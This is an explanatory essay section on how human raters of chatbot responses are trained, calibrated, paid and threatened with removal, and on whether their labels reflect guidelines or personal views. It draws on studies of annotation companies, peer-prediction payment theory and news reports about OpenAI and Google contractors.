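One answer to these criticisms in the methods literature comes from *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding language data, which treats disagreement partly as information about the coding scheme. Two coders work on the same material, calculate their agreement, inspect the cases where they differed and refine the procedure. They repeat this until agreement is adequate. With this approach, the rule about closing offers would go into the guidelines, where others could read it and object.

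Discussion can also catch mistakes in the guidelines that would not show up in any agreement score, such as the earlier rule against medical advice that overlooked emergencies. The one rater who broke that rule could explain why, and the others would probably see at once that it needs an exception. Sessions also correct plain misreadings like Marta's, which there is no reason to preserve.

*Taming our Wild Data*, a paper on analysing collections of real language, recommends defining categories precisely and splitting the coding into smaller steps. Both can raise agreement without raters deferring to each other, much as *Safe RLHF* did by asking about helpfulness and safety separately. The paper also acknowledges a "sometimes tense relation between reliability and validity". A very precise rule, such as counting every closing offer as padding, is easy to apply consistently but may define padding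 poorly.

Repeating the procedure until agreement is adequate can also let coders pass by chance. Suppose two coders truly agree 75% of the time, never improve, and need to agree on 16 of 20 new items to pass. They have a 41% chance of passing any one round and an 80% chance of passing at least one of three. A developer can guard against this with a larger final test that it runs only once.

Discussion can correct the reference answers as well as the raters, but only if the trainer is willing and able to change the references. The trainer can easily measure this by recording, for each disagreement a session resolves, whether the raters adopted the reference answer or the reference was changed to match theirs. If no reference has changed in dozens of sessions, either the references were remarkably good from the start or the raters' objections aren't reaching anyone who can act on them.

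### Who settles a question at an annotation company

At the annotation companies that researchers have observed most closely, raters' questions went up a chain of command that ended with the client. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks in 2019 at two companies that label images. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, on regular salaries. The one in Sofia used around 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture. The researchers observed the work and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

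One Sofia project, which involved outlining damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client, began with a meeting much like the session described above. The company's founder, whom the study calls Eva, explained the client's instructions in English and showed examples, and an annotator called Ali translated into Arabic. Everyone then tried the task while Ali walked around answering questions. Later, if workers' labels were visibly inconsistent, Ali called them back to the office for what Eva called "alignment meetings", which were meant to achieve "the standardization of everyone's understanding". In her experience, most problems came from people interpreting the requirements differently, and few from laziness.

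Neither Ali nor the other annotators knew what the client would use the pictures for. Not knowing the purpose limits what annotators can learn from a meeting. An annotator who knows that an insurer will use the labels to process claims can work out whether a faint scratch matters. Without that information, she can only ask what the client wants.

In Buenos Aires, the researchers observed a team working without the usual instructions. A potential client had asked several companies to classify vehicles in footage from a petrol station, using categories of their own. The team quickly settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and then had to decide whether an SUV was a car. Like Joel, they looked to an assessor's standard, although their assessor wasn't in the room. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said the quality analyst.

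Elisabeth, a reviewer on the same team, described an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along". She may have been wrong, since the client's instructions were apparently clear, but in the system she described, the client would have made the final decision either way. Annotators took their questions to a reviewer, who could pass them on to a team leader, then the quality department, and finally the client. At both companies, people settled doubts this way more often than by discussing them with colleagues or measuring agreement. When asked to define quality, most informants at the annotation companies said, in some form, that it meant doing what the client expects.

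Another Sofia project shows that annotators may raise few objections to questionable categories. A client wanted every face in a collection of phone pictures labelled by sex, age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. None of the seven refers to the region most of the workers came from. Yet the annotators told the researchers that the task was straightforward, and Ali recalled no questions about it. Eva said the team would have asked the client if it had been unsure, because "we usually obey everything that they say". Annotators could agree perfectly on such labels and still describe many of the people in the pictures poorly.

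Miceli and colleagues interpret this as clients imposing meanings on workers, and through them on the data. The workers mostly didn't experience it that way. They found the labels obvious, thought the client knew best, and often preferred clear instructions because deadlines were short. The researchers see this as part of how the imposition works, since people rarely question categories that seem natural to them. That may be right, but the interviews don't settle it, because an annotator who finds a label obvious might have internalised the client's view or might have held the same view all along. Answers like "It's easy" are also weak evidence of what the annotators in Sofia thought, since most of them spoke limited English and tended to give simplified answers, and the founder had helped select them.

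The study shows who had the authority to decide what a label meant, but not how much the meetings changed the labels, because the researchers did not compare workers' answers before and after. It also covers image labelling, at two companies chosen partly because they had clear hierarchies and were willing to admit researchers. Choosing between two chatbot responses leaves more room for opinion than outlining a dent in a picture, so raters may disagree more and a trainer may have more to standardise. The basic working arrangement is more similar, since chatbot raters also work for a vendor that has to satisfy a client.

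### Manuals, calibration sets and raters left alone

Some raters of Google's chatbot describe a job much like applying a client's instructions. One worker in a newspaper report that Casilli quotes joined the vendor GlobalLogic in spring 2024 and worked on projects including Gemini. She would see a prompt and two responses, choose the response that best matched the guidelines, and rate it for any violations. In training, then, she mostly learns what the guidelines mean.

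Google has used a similar approach for its search engine. Google says that more than 10,000 search quality raters around the world work from one set of guidelines, which it publishes. According to the transcript of a company video in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*, every rater studies the guidelines and takes a test on them before starting. That many raters can hardly discuss their disagreements as a group, so Google presumably relies mostly on the guidelines and the test to standardise ratings. Search raters judge quality, so their work is closer to chatbot rating than labelling cars is. But Google uses their ratings to evaluate changes to the search engine, whereas chatbot developers often train models directly on ratings.

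Vendors of chatbot ratings use calibration as a selling point. Welo Data's *The AI Training Guide* (2026), which also advertises the company's services, describes a procedure close to the first and last steps of the session above. Raters complete calibration sets before production, and the vendor measures their agreement. They start work only after showing that they understand the guidelines and can apply them consistently. Welo Data treats this agreement as a test of the guidelines as well as the raters, which allows for the kind of correction that *Achieving Reliability* recommends.

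After that, the company watches for drift and responds with retraining, clearer guidelines or "workforce changes". The guide doesn't explain how to tell a rater who has become careless from one who has come to doubt a rule after seeing it applied to hundreds of cases. It also calls for a formal process for contested labels, so that raters don't settle them alone. The resulting decisions help to create new gold labels, so a reviewer's decision in one dispute can become the fixed answer for raters who never heard the arguments.

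In its guide, Welo Data reports 92–99% agreement on its safety programmes across several markets. That is far above the roughly 60–80% that developers reported for preferences, but the company doesn't say which labels raters used or give a figure corrected for chance. If nearly all the responses were safe, raters could agree that often while rarely flagging the same responses as unsafe. The company also doesn't report agreement before calibration, so it's unclear how much of the agreement came from calibration.

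Calibrating raters across countries is harder because, as Welo Data points out, translated English guidelines miss differences in what people consider appropriate. The company advises clients to have native speakers work from guidelines written in their own language. If a trainer in one country then calibrates everyone against a single reference, the session may erase the differences the local guidelines were meant to preserve. With a separate reference for each country, raters can agree closely with others in their country and still give the developer different answers to the same question than raters elsewhere.

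Not all raters get training or calibration sessions. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who rates chatbot responses against a rubric for Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, mostly in 30-minute blocks that she fits around other work. A communications expert interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* got her job through an automated interview and described her onboarding as steep, isolating and lacking human guidance. These individual accounts can't show how common the experience is. But a rater who works alone has no colleague to defer to and no meeting in which to point out a bad rule. She has to learn the standard from the written instructions and from what happens to the work she submits.

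## How do pay and the threat of removal affect a rater's answers?

A rater who works alone learns how the vendor judged her answers mostly from what it does next. It pays for the task or rejects it, and it offers her more work or removes her. If she can tell which answers earn money, she has a reason to give them regardless of what she thinks of the responses she is rating.

### Ways of paying for a judgment

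SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, distinguishes two kinds of vendor. Outsourcing firms such as Appen and Telus Digital typically employ or contract workers. Platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI have large pools of online workers who complete work by the project or task.

Hourly pay gives a rater no direct reason to hurry or to prefer one answer, although she still needs the vendor to keep giving her hours. Pay per task rewards speed. At $1.25 a task, she earns $15 an hour if she spends five minutes on each and $37.50 if she skims each in two. A vendor can counter this by paying a bonus for accuracy or refusing to pay for rejected work, but her income then depends on whether her answers match what someone else considers correct.

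Many vendors also limit the time they pay for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. One Telus worker said he got five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. If he took ten minutes, he said, he was still paid for five, which would cut a wage of $14 an hour to $7. A former worker on Scale AI's platform Outlier said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing.

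Raters also go unpaid for other time, which makes each accepted task matter more. About 53% of survey respondents said they received no pay for taking qualification tests, and only 30% said they were paid while no tasks were available. These percentages may not hold for the whole workforce, because the organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The sample also includes content moderators and writers as well as raters.

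### A dollar for matching

The pressure toward conformity is easiest to see in a scheme called output agreement, which pays a rater when her answer matches another rater's. Suppose a match pays $1, and a rater judges a response harmful but expects 70% of the others to call it harmless. She can expect to earn $0.30 if she answers honestly and $0.70 if she answers "harmless".

A rater who thinks the response is harmless and expects 70% of the others to say so has no such conflict. *Partial Truthfulness* and similar papers therefore study what raters believe about each other as well as about the item. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) explains that honesty can be a stable outcome of output agreement if each rater, whatever her view, thinks others probably share it. A rater who knows she is in the minority doesn't meet that condition.

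If all 100 raters in a pool know that 70 of them find the response harmless, everyone earns the most by answering "harmless". Agreement rises to 100% without the vendor removing or retraining anyone, and the labels don't show that 30 raters disagreed. Raters could even agree to call every response harmless and collect the full dollar each time without reading anything.

Some dissenters would still report their real views because they wrongly expect most other raters to agree with them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to pay for answers nobody can check, mentions this tendency to overestimate agreement, known as the false-consensus effect. These dissenters may change their answers once they see how often they go unpaid.

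Von Ahn and Dabbish used output agreement in a 2004 computer game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for typing the same description. For a picture of an unusual breed of dog, "dog" is a safe answer. A player who recognises the breed gains nothing by naming it unless she thinks her partner recognises it too. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved that output agreement draws out common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on, but not what only one person knows or thinks. They also showed that when answers can't be verified, common knowledge is essentially the best any scheme can obtain without further assumptions about what participants know.

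The guidelines are the obvious common knowledge among chatbot raters, since every rater has read them and knows that the others have too. Raters can't see each other's private opinions, so paying them for matching answers should pull those answers toward the guidelines, even if the developer only meant to discourage careless work. This is an inference from the theory, since Waggoner and Chen did not study chatbot ratings. A vendor can create the same incentive without paying for each match, by giving the best-paid projects to raters with high agreement scores or by dropping those whose scores fall too low.

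### Paying for private judgment

Economists and computer scientists have tried to design payments that reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows why such payments need assumptions about what raters believe. Suppose Lena finds a response harmful, Omar finds it harmless, and both expect 70% of the others to say "harmless". If the payment depends only on their answers and other people's, each answer has the same expected pay for Lena as for Omar. A rule that pays Omar more for saying "harmless" would therefore also pay Lena more for saying it, so it can't reward both of them for honesty.

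The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, gets around this by assuming that Lena and Omar would not expect the same thing. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The scheme scores an answer by how much more common it turns out to be than raters predicted:

score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and a separate payment rewards accurate predictions. To see how this works, suppose everyone knows that either 36% or 12% of a large pool finds this kind of response harmful, and that the two are equally likely. Lena's own reaction is evidence for the higher figure. She now thinks it three times as likely as the lower one and expects 30% of raters to agree with her. Omar's reaction is evidence for the lower figure, so he expects only 22% to say "harmful". If everyone else is honest,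 their expected scores are:

| Rater | Expected score for "harmful" | Expected score for "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Lena, who finds it harmful | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| Omar, who finds it harmless | −0.22 | +0.01 |

Lena expects to be in the minority, but she still earns more by answering honestly because she expects her answer to be more common than Omar and others like him predict. Under output agreement, she would lose 40 cents on every dollar by being honest.

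The scheme depends on raters starting with the same beliefs about the pool and learning something about others from their own reactions. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) describes such a common belief as part of the standard setting for these schemes. Experienced raters may not learn anything about others from their own reactions. If everyone already knows that exactly 30% of raters object to this kind of response, everyone predicts 30%, both answers score zero, and nobody gains by being honest. Raters from different countries may also start with different beliefs about what other people find harmful.

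Multi-task peer prediction pays two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts what they would earn for matching labels on two different items. Despite the name, raters don't have to predict anything. The pair in the earlier example each flagged 20 of 100 responses and gave the same label to 80. Their labels match 80% of the time on the same response and about 68% of the time on different responses. At a dollar a match, they earn an average of 80 − 68 = 12 cents per item. If they flag nothing, both match rates are 100%, so they earn nothing for agreeing blindly. The difference between the two match rates is the numerator of Cohen's kappa.

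Raters can earn more by agreeing on something easier to spot than harm. If both raters flag every response that contains a swear word, and a fifth of the responses do, they always match on the same item and earn 100 − 68 = 32 cents, nearly three times what they earned by judging honestly.

Ana, the careful rater who rejects the rule allowing general information about crime, would also lose money. Suppose the other raters follow the guidelines and flag 20% of responses. Ana flags those and another 20% that contain general information about crime. Her label matches another rater's 80% of the time on the same item and 56% of the time on different items, so she earns 24 cents. She would earn 32 cents if she followed the guidelines. The theory assumes that a rater can predict another's label only from her own judgment of the response, but Ana can also predict it from the guidelines.

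*Water from Two Rocks* (2018) makes a version of this assumption for a scheme that pays honest raters according to how much their private information reveals about each other's. Their information must be independent once the underlying truth is known. Two doctors who separately examine a patient might come close, since the patient's illness is the main thing linking their diagnoses. But if two raters both dislike swearing because they grew up in similar families, their answers are linked by their upbringing as well as by the response they are rating. It is also hard to say what the underlying truth would be for a value judgment.

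### Contracts that pay for attention

Two papers by overlapping teams apply another branch of economics, principal–agent theory, to chatbot raters. In a principal–agent model, one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it can't fully observe. Here the principal is the company developing the chatbot and the agent is the rater. The company sees her answers but not how carefully she read. It announces how it will pay, and she then decides how much effort the pay is worth.

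In Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions, the company estimates a rater's attention from her answers to a set of gold items. It pays her a base salary, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a test. For the earlier 20-item test, the table compares a $5 bonus for matching at least 16 items with a payment of 25 cents for each item matched. We assume that an attentive rater matches the gold answer 95% of the time and an inattentive one guesses.

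| Share of items read carefully | Share matching gold | Expected pass/fail bonus | Expected per-item bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 75% | $2.07 | $3.75 |
| 89% | 90% | $4.78 | $4.50 |
| 100% | 95% | $4.99 | $4.75 |

The pass/fail bonus gives her a strong reason to raise her attention from 56% to 89%, which is worth $2.71, but going further is worth only about 20 cents. With 100 gold items and a pass mark of 80, she would pass so reliably at 89% attention that going further would be worth less than a cent. Using more gold items therefore doesn't automatically make raters more careful. The company could raise the pass mark, but attentive raters would then fail more often through bad luck.

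Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how far a company falls short of what it could achieve if it could see the rater's effort directly, and how fast that shortfall shrinks as the company checks more items, n. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass/fail bonus, and to 1/n with pay that rises steadily with the average score. No other type of contract shrinks it at a faster rate than 1/n. If these formulas held exactly at small numbers, going from 25 checked items to 100 would cut the shortfall by about 58% with the pass/fail bonus and 75% with steadily rising pay.

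The golden-question contract relies on clear gold items to distinguish inattention from honest differences in preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* argues that having experts check raters, the usual industry practice, works poorly for preferences because raters legitimately differ. It proposes paying raters for self-consistency instead. A rater paid this way gains nothing by guessing what others would say, so Ana could report her own view of crime without losing money. But she could also earn the full bonus with almost no effort by always choosing the longer response, since that choice is easy to repeat.

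In these models, a rater either answers carefully or picks at random to save effort. The models leave out the rater who reads carefully and then gives the answer she thinks the company wants. Such a rater would look ideal when checked against gold items. *How Humans Help LLMs* contrasts its approach with a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, in which raters deliberately misreport to pull the final result toward their own preferences. A developer's pool could include all of these raters, and a bonus that discourages one kind of distortion may reward another.

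### What removal costs a rater

Losing access to work can matter much more to a rater than a bonus. Respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which together come to $435 a week. If a rater would need eight weeks to find similar work, removal would cost her $3,480. A five-minute task pays $1.25. If an unusual answer raises her chance of removal by just one in a thousand, it costs her an expected $3.48, almost three times what the task pays. She would have to care a good deal about the answer to give it.

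Raters can rarely tell how much risk of removal they face. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing, while 50% found the metrics somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. About 31% reported a suspension, and 88% of those said it was unpaid. A former Outlier worker described being suspended for three months for violating "community guidelines", until a manager who knew the worker intervened. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension.

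Raters judged by an unclear metric could become more cautious, because any answer might count against them. They also find it harder to conform, since they can't aim at a standard they don't know. One worker asked how anyone could improve without knowing why their work had been rejected. Another, at GlobalLogic, said the vendor expected 97% accuracy although its documents didn't cover the range of responses raters had to judge.

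The accounts include disputes over judgment. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the projects were subjective, although the people running them "like to say it is objective". The worker, whose field is business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answer on the subject. According to the worker, managers sometimes discouraged appeals and advised doing more good tasks to raise the average instead. That advice may help a worker keep the job, but it leaves the reviewer's mistake in the data.

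Time pressure also discourages disagreement, because explaining an unusual answer takes longer than giving the expected one, and the extra minutes may be unpaid. Among the 69% of respondents who worked to estimated task times, more than half said the times were often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because of the limit, and 33% did so often every week. If difficult or contested items take longer, raters who answer quickly may end up with a disproportionate share of them.

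Victoria, the communications expert whose lonely onboarding bianet described, went from billing twenty hours a week to billing only three hours over her last two weeks, after the project had taken on many more people. The client had also cut the time allowed for each task, and pay was withheld for overruns. Her colleagues worried openly that one poorly rated task could end their jobs. AFP reported that workers in Kenya for Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, said it cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. In April 2026, Scale also agreed to a $12.5 million settlement of claims that included unpaid time spent waiting for work. Raters who hear such stories may come to feel that careful disagreement is too risky.

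All of this evidence concerns what workers experienced or feared, not how pay changed their labels. A developer could measure that by randomly assigning raters from one pool to hourly pay alone, hourly pay with a bonus for matching others, or hourly pay with a bonus for self-consistency. All raters would first judge some contested responses privately, with no money at stake, and then judge similar responses under their assigned rule. The experiment would also need some factual items. If both bonuses raised accuracy on those items, but only the matching bonus moved contested answers toward the majority, then the matching bonus would have changed more than raters' effort.

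### OpenAI's contractors and the check for authenticity

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real users' ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. The article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), drew on leaked documents and interviews. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* adds that the contractors score several versions of a reply from one to seven, according to set aims such as less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. A rater who likes emojis therefore has to mark them down, so her score can record how well a reply meets OpenAI's aims but not how much she enjoyed reading it.

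Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that one reviewer earned more than $50 an hour and found the guidelines often contradictory and constantly changing. Better pay may attract more careful people, but it also raises the cost of losing the job. Assuming the same hours and eight-week job search as before, a rater paid $50 an hour would lose $11,600 if removed.

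A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on three contractors working on OpenAI projects. All three said that reviewers may not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told 404 Media that it hires experts for their judgment and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

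A rater who pastes every task into a chatbot might match the guidelines very well and never contradict herself. Her labels would then pass gold-label checks and agreement thresholds without containing any human judgment. A ban on AI addresses this problem, at least if raters use their own judgment once they stop using AI.

Reviewers have to recognise AI use without software. According to one internal document, detection tools are unreliable and reviewers should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Honest raters' work can show these clues too. In an invented example, if 10% of raters use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the honest ones, 36% of the suspects are honest. A vendor should therefore investigate before it dismisses anyone.

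The document also told reviewers not to explain their suspicions to raters, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The reason is sound, but the policy leaves honest raters who fall under suspicion without a specific accusation to answer. Other raters may start to work more slowly or avoid dashes to be safe. These changes might not affect which response they prefer, but they could affect their written critiques, which developers may also use for training.

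A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst on purpose. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor more fully. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, given the hundreds of other raters, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

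A good gold-label check should have caught this contractor, since someone who clicks at random would pass the 20-item test described earlier about 0.6% of the time, and someone who picks the worst response would do even worse. Perhaps the projects had few hidden items, or the contractor recognised them and answered them properly. One anonymous account isn't enough to tell which explanation is right or how common such behaviour is. The contractor may be right that one bad rater has little effect on an average. If 99 of 100 raters choose the better response 80% of the time and the last always chooses the worse one, the overall share of better choices falls only to 79.2%. But many developers collect only one label per comparison, so no other rater's answer offsets a bad one.

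### When a rater may not skip

Pay rules and the threat of removal affect which questions a rater tries to answer as well as how she answers them. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, raters of Google's Gemini were instructed until December 2024 to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise to rate it, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, raters at GlobalLogic were not to skip prompts that required specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

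One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

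Google's argument works if the ratings for each part stay separate. Suppose one response to a question about heart medication gives a dangerous dose in a clear table, and another gives the correct dose in a dense paragraph. A rater without medical training can fairly say that the table is easier to read, but if she must also choose an overall winner, she may choose the table. The developer then needs to keep her note about expertise with the label so that it can exclude her answer from any measure of medical accuracy. If it keeps only the winner, the dataset records a preference for the dangerous dose, and other untrained raters who also like the table will appear to confirm it.

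## Does the resulting data record the developer's standard or the rater's own view?

The rater who picks the response with the clear table and the dangerous dose may be reporting her own taste, or she may think the guidelines call for a rater without medical training to choose this way. The label is the same in both cases. Whether it records her taste or the developer's standard depends partly on what the developer asked her to do.

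### Two ways to ask for a label

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters report their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a single belief that the guidelines set out. For the pair about breaking into office buildings, a descriptive question would be "Which response would you rather receive?" and a prescriptive one would be "Which response follows the safety guidelines better?" A rater who finds the guidelines too lax can choose the refusal for the first question and the general answer for the second without contradicting herself.

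Disagreement between raters means different things under the two approaches. If the task is prescriptive, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should fix the problem. If it is descriptive, the disagreement may be what the developer wanted to learn, and a low agreement score doesn't mean the raters did badly. But a few raters recruited online may not represent the people who use the chatbot, which is a problem for descriptive data as it is for any survey. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

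Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing one approach, though they don't favour either. Without a choice, the data neither show what people think nor reflect one policy applied consistently. Two of the 11 abusive-language datasets they reviewed didn't clearly fit either approach. In one, raters had to look for a "problematic" hashtag, which sounds like a rule but leaves each rater to decide what is problematic. The word "helpful" in guidelines for chatbot ratings can also leave that decision to the rater.

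### The same posts with three sets of instructions

To test how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people in the UK label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. They recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, with equal numbers of men and women in each:

- The descriptive group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The researchers told them to ignore what other people might think.
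- The prescriptive group said whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. They received detailed guidelines and an instruction to disregard their own feelings.
- The control group answered the same question about criteria, but with only a short definition. It described hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

| Group | Average agreement between raters | Fleiss' kappa |
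|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

If 20 raters split 17 to 3 on every post, 73% of pairs of raters agree, and if they split 19 to 1, 90% agree. The raters with detailed guidelines were therefore close to unanimous, and their high kappa shows that this was not because they gave nearly every post the same label.

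The researchers assigned raters to groups at random, so those with detailed guidelines probably felt much the same about the posts as those in the descriptive group. If disagreement was spread fairly evenly over the posts, then on a typical post at least two of the 20 raters with detailed guidelines gave an answer they would not have given if asked how they felt. Instructions can therefore change the labels in a dataset even if the developer removes no raters and pays no bonus for conformity.

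Raters given the short definition agreed with each other about as often as raters asked to report their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views. A developer that gives raters one sentence on what "helpful" means may likewise be collecting personal opinions, even if it describes the labels as ratings against a criterion.

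The experiment doesn't show which part of the longer instructions worked. Besides giving guidelines, the detailed group's prompt told raters to set their feelings aside, which the control group's prompt did not. The guidelines probably account for most of the effect, since people can hardly agree on detailed criteria they have never seen.

Röttger and colleagues also measured how often raters agreed with one another, not how often they gave the answer that the people who wrote the guidelines would have given. The two can differ, because twenty people can misread a rule in the same way. The team used only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so agreement had more room to rise than it would have had in a random sample.

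The experiment concerned hate speech, for which guidelines can list protected groups and forbidden kinds of abuse. It may be harder to write such precise rules for judging which of two chatbot responses is better. The experiment also didn't include gold-label checks, accuracy bonuses or calibration sessions, so it can't show how much they would add. In practice, their effects are hard to separate from those of the guidelines. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) advises teams that want raters to apply one standard to provide both specific rules and gold-standard examples of difficult cases. If the raters then agree, they may have learned the standard from the rules or from the examples.

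### Raters can pick up patterns nobody intended

Examples in the guidelines can influence data in unintended ways. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks that crowdworkers had helped to write. For each benchmark, they identified the most common wording pattern in the examples given to crowdworkers. On average, this pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the items that crowdworkers produced. In one task, about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the resulting questions.

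People naturally ask about duration with "how long", so this match alone doesn't prove copying. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with or without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. In a second task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. The examples seem to have narrowed what the students wrote, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants.

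These people were writing questions, not judging responses. The closest parallel is a project such as Llama 2, for which raters wrote prompts as well as comparing responses. A similar effect on comparisons is still plausible. If every example of a good response in the guidelines is a numbered list, a rater may start to favour lists. The labels would then record a preference that the developer never meant to express and the rater didn't originally have.

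Rewording a rule without changing its meaning can also affect raters' answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier research in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the tasks were equivalent. That drop of 0.09 is much smaller than the difference of 0.58 between Röttger and colleagues' descriptive and prescriptive groups. The content of detailed rules therefore probably matters more than their phrasing, although this comparison is between studies with different tasks.

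In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, skilled raters also scored chatbot answers under several paraphrases of the same instructions, with at least three raters for each of 650 items. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.71, on a scale the researchers adjusted to run from 0 to 1. Raters with identical instructions disagree too, so this figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

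### Where the guidelines run out

Guidelines can't settle every case, and raters have to decide the rest. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. They sort pairs of responses by what a list of principles implies about them:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
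- Conflict: one principle favours one response, and another favours the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

Suppose a user says he is tired and can't concentrate. One response tells him to relax and get some sleep, and the other lists possible causes, including a brain tumour. A principle about reducing anxiety favours the first response, and one about accuracy may favour the second. A rater with both principles but no ranking of them must decide which matters more.

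Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict and leave the choice to the rater in two datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU's Safe-RLHF. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used 21 from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o decide which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither response, and when they favoured neither, the choice was also left to the rater.

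When the principles were in consensus, human labels contradicted them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and, for raters' overall preference, 14.4% of the time in PKU's data. Buyl and colleagues call this "arbitrariness", but the raters had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about helpfulness and harm. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests treating such labels as cases of misreading or ignoring the principles, which doesn't fit raters who were never shown them.

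Some of the mismatch may also come from how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. When Buyl and colleagues asked language models which response was better, GPT-4o went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases on Anthropic's data, which is expected because GPT-4o had supplied that consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. The human figures are therefore weak evidence that raters ignore their instructions, but they do show that the labels can't be reliably reconstructed from a plausible list of principles.

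Buyl and colleagues also calculated which principle the human labels agreed with when two conflicted. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the most weight, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the least. No principle took priority every time. A developer could use this method to find priorities that it never wrote down, but the method would not show whose priorities they are. The raters in this part of the data were judging harm, so the low weight on helpfulness may reflect the question they were asked rather than their values.

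Raters don't necessarily give their own view when the guidelines don't cover a case. The image labellers in Buenos Aires who worked without instructions tried to guess what the client would value most. A chatbot rater who worries about what a reviewer will think may do the same.

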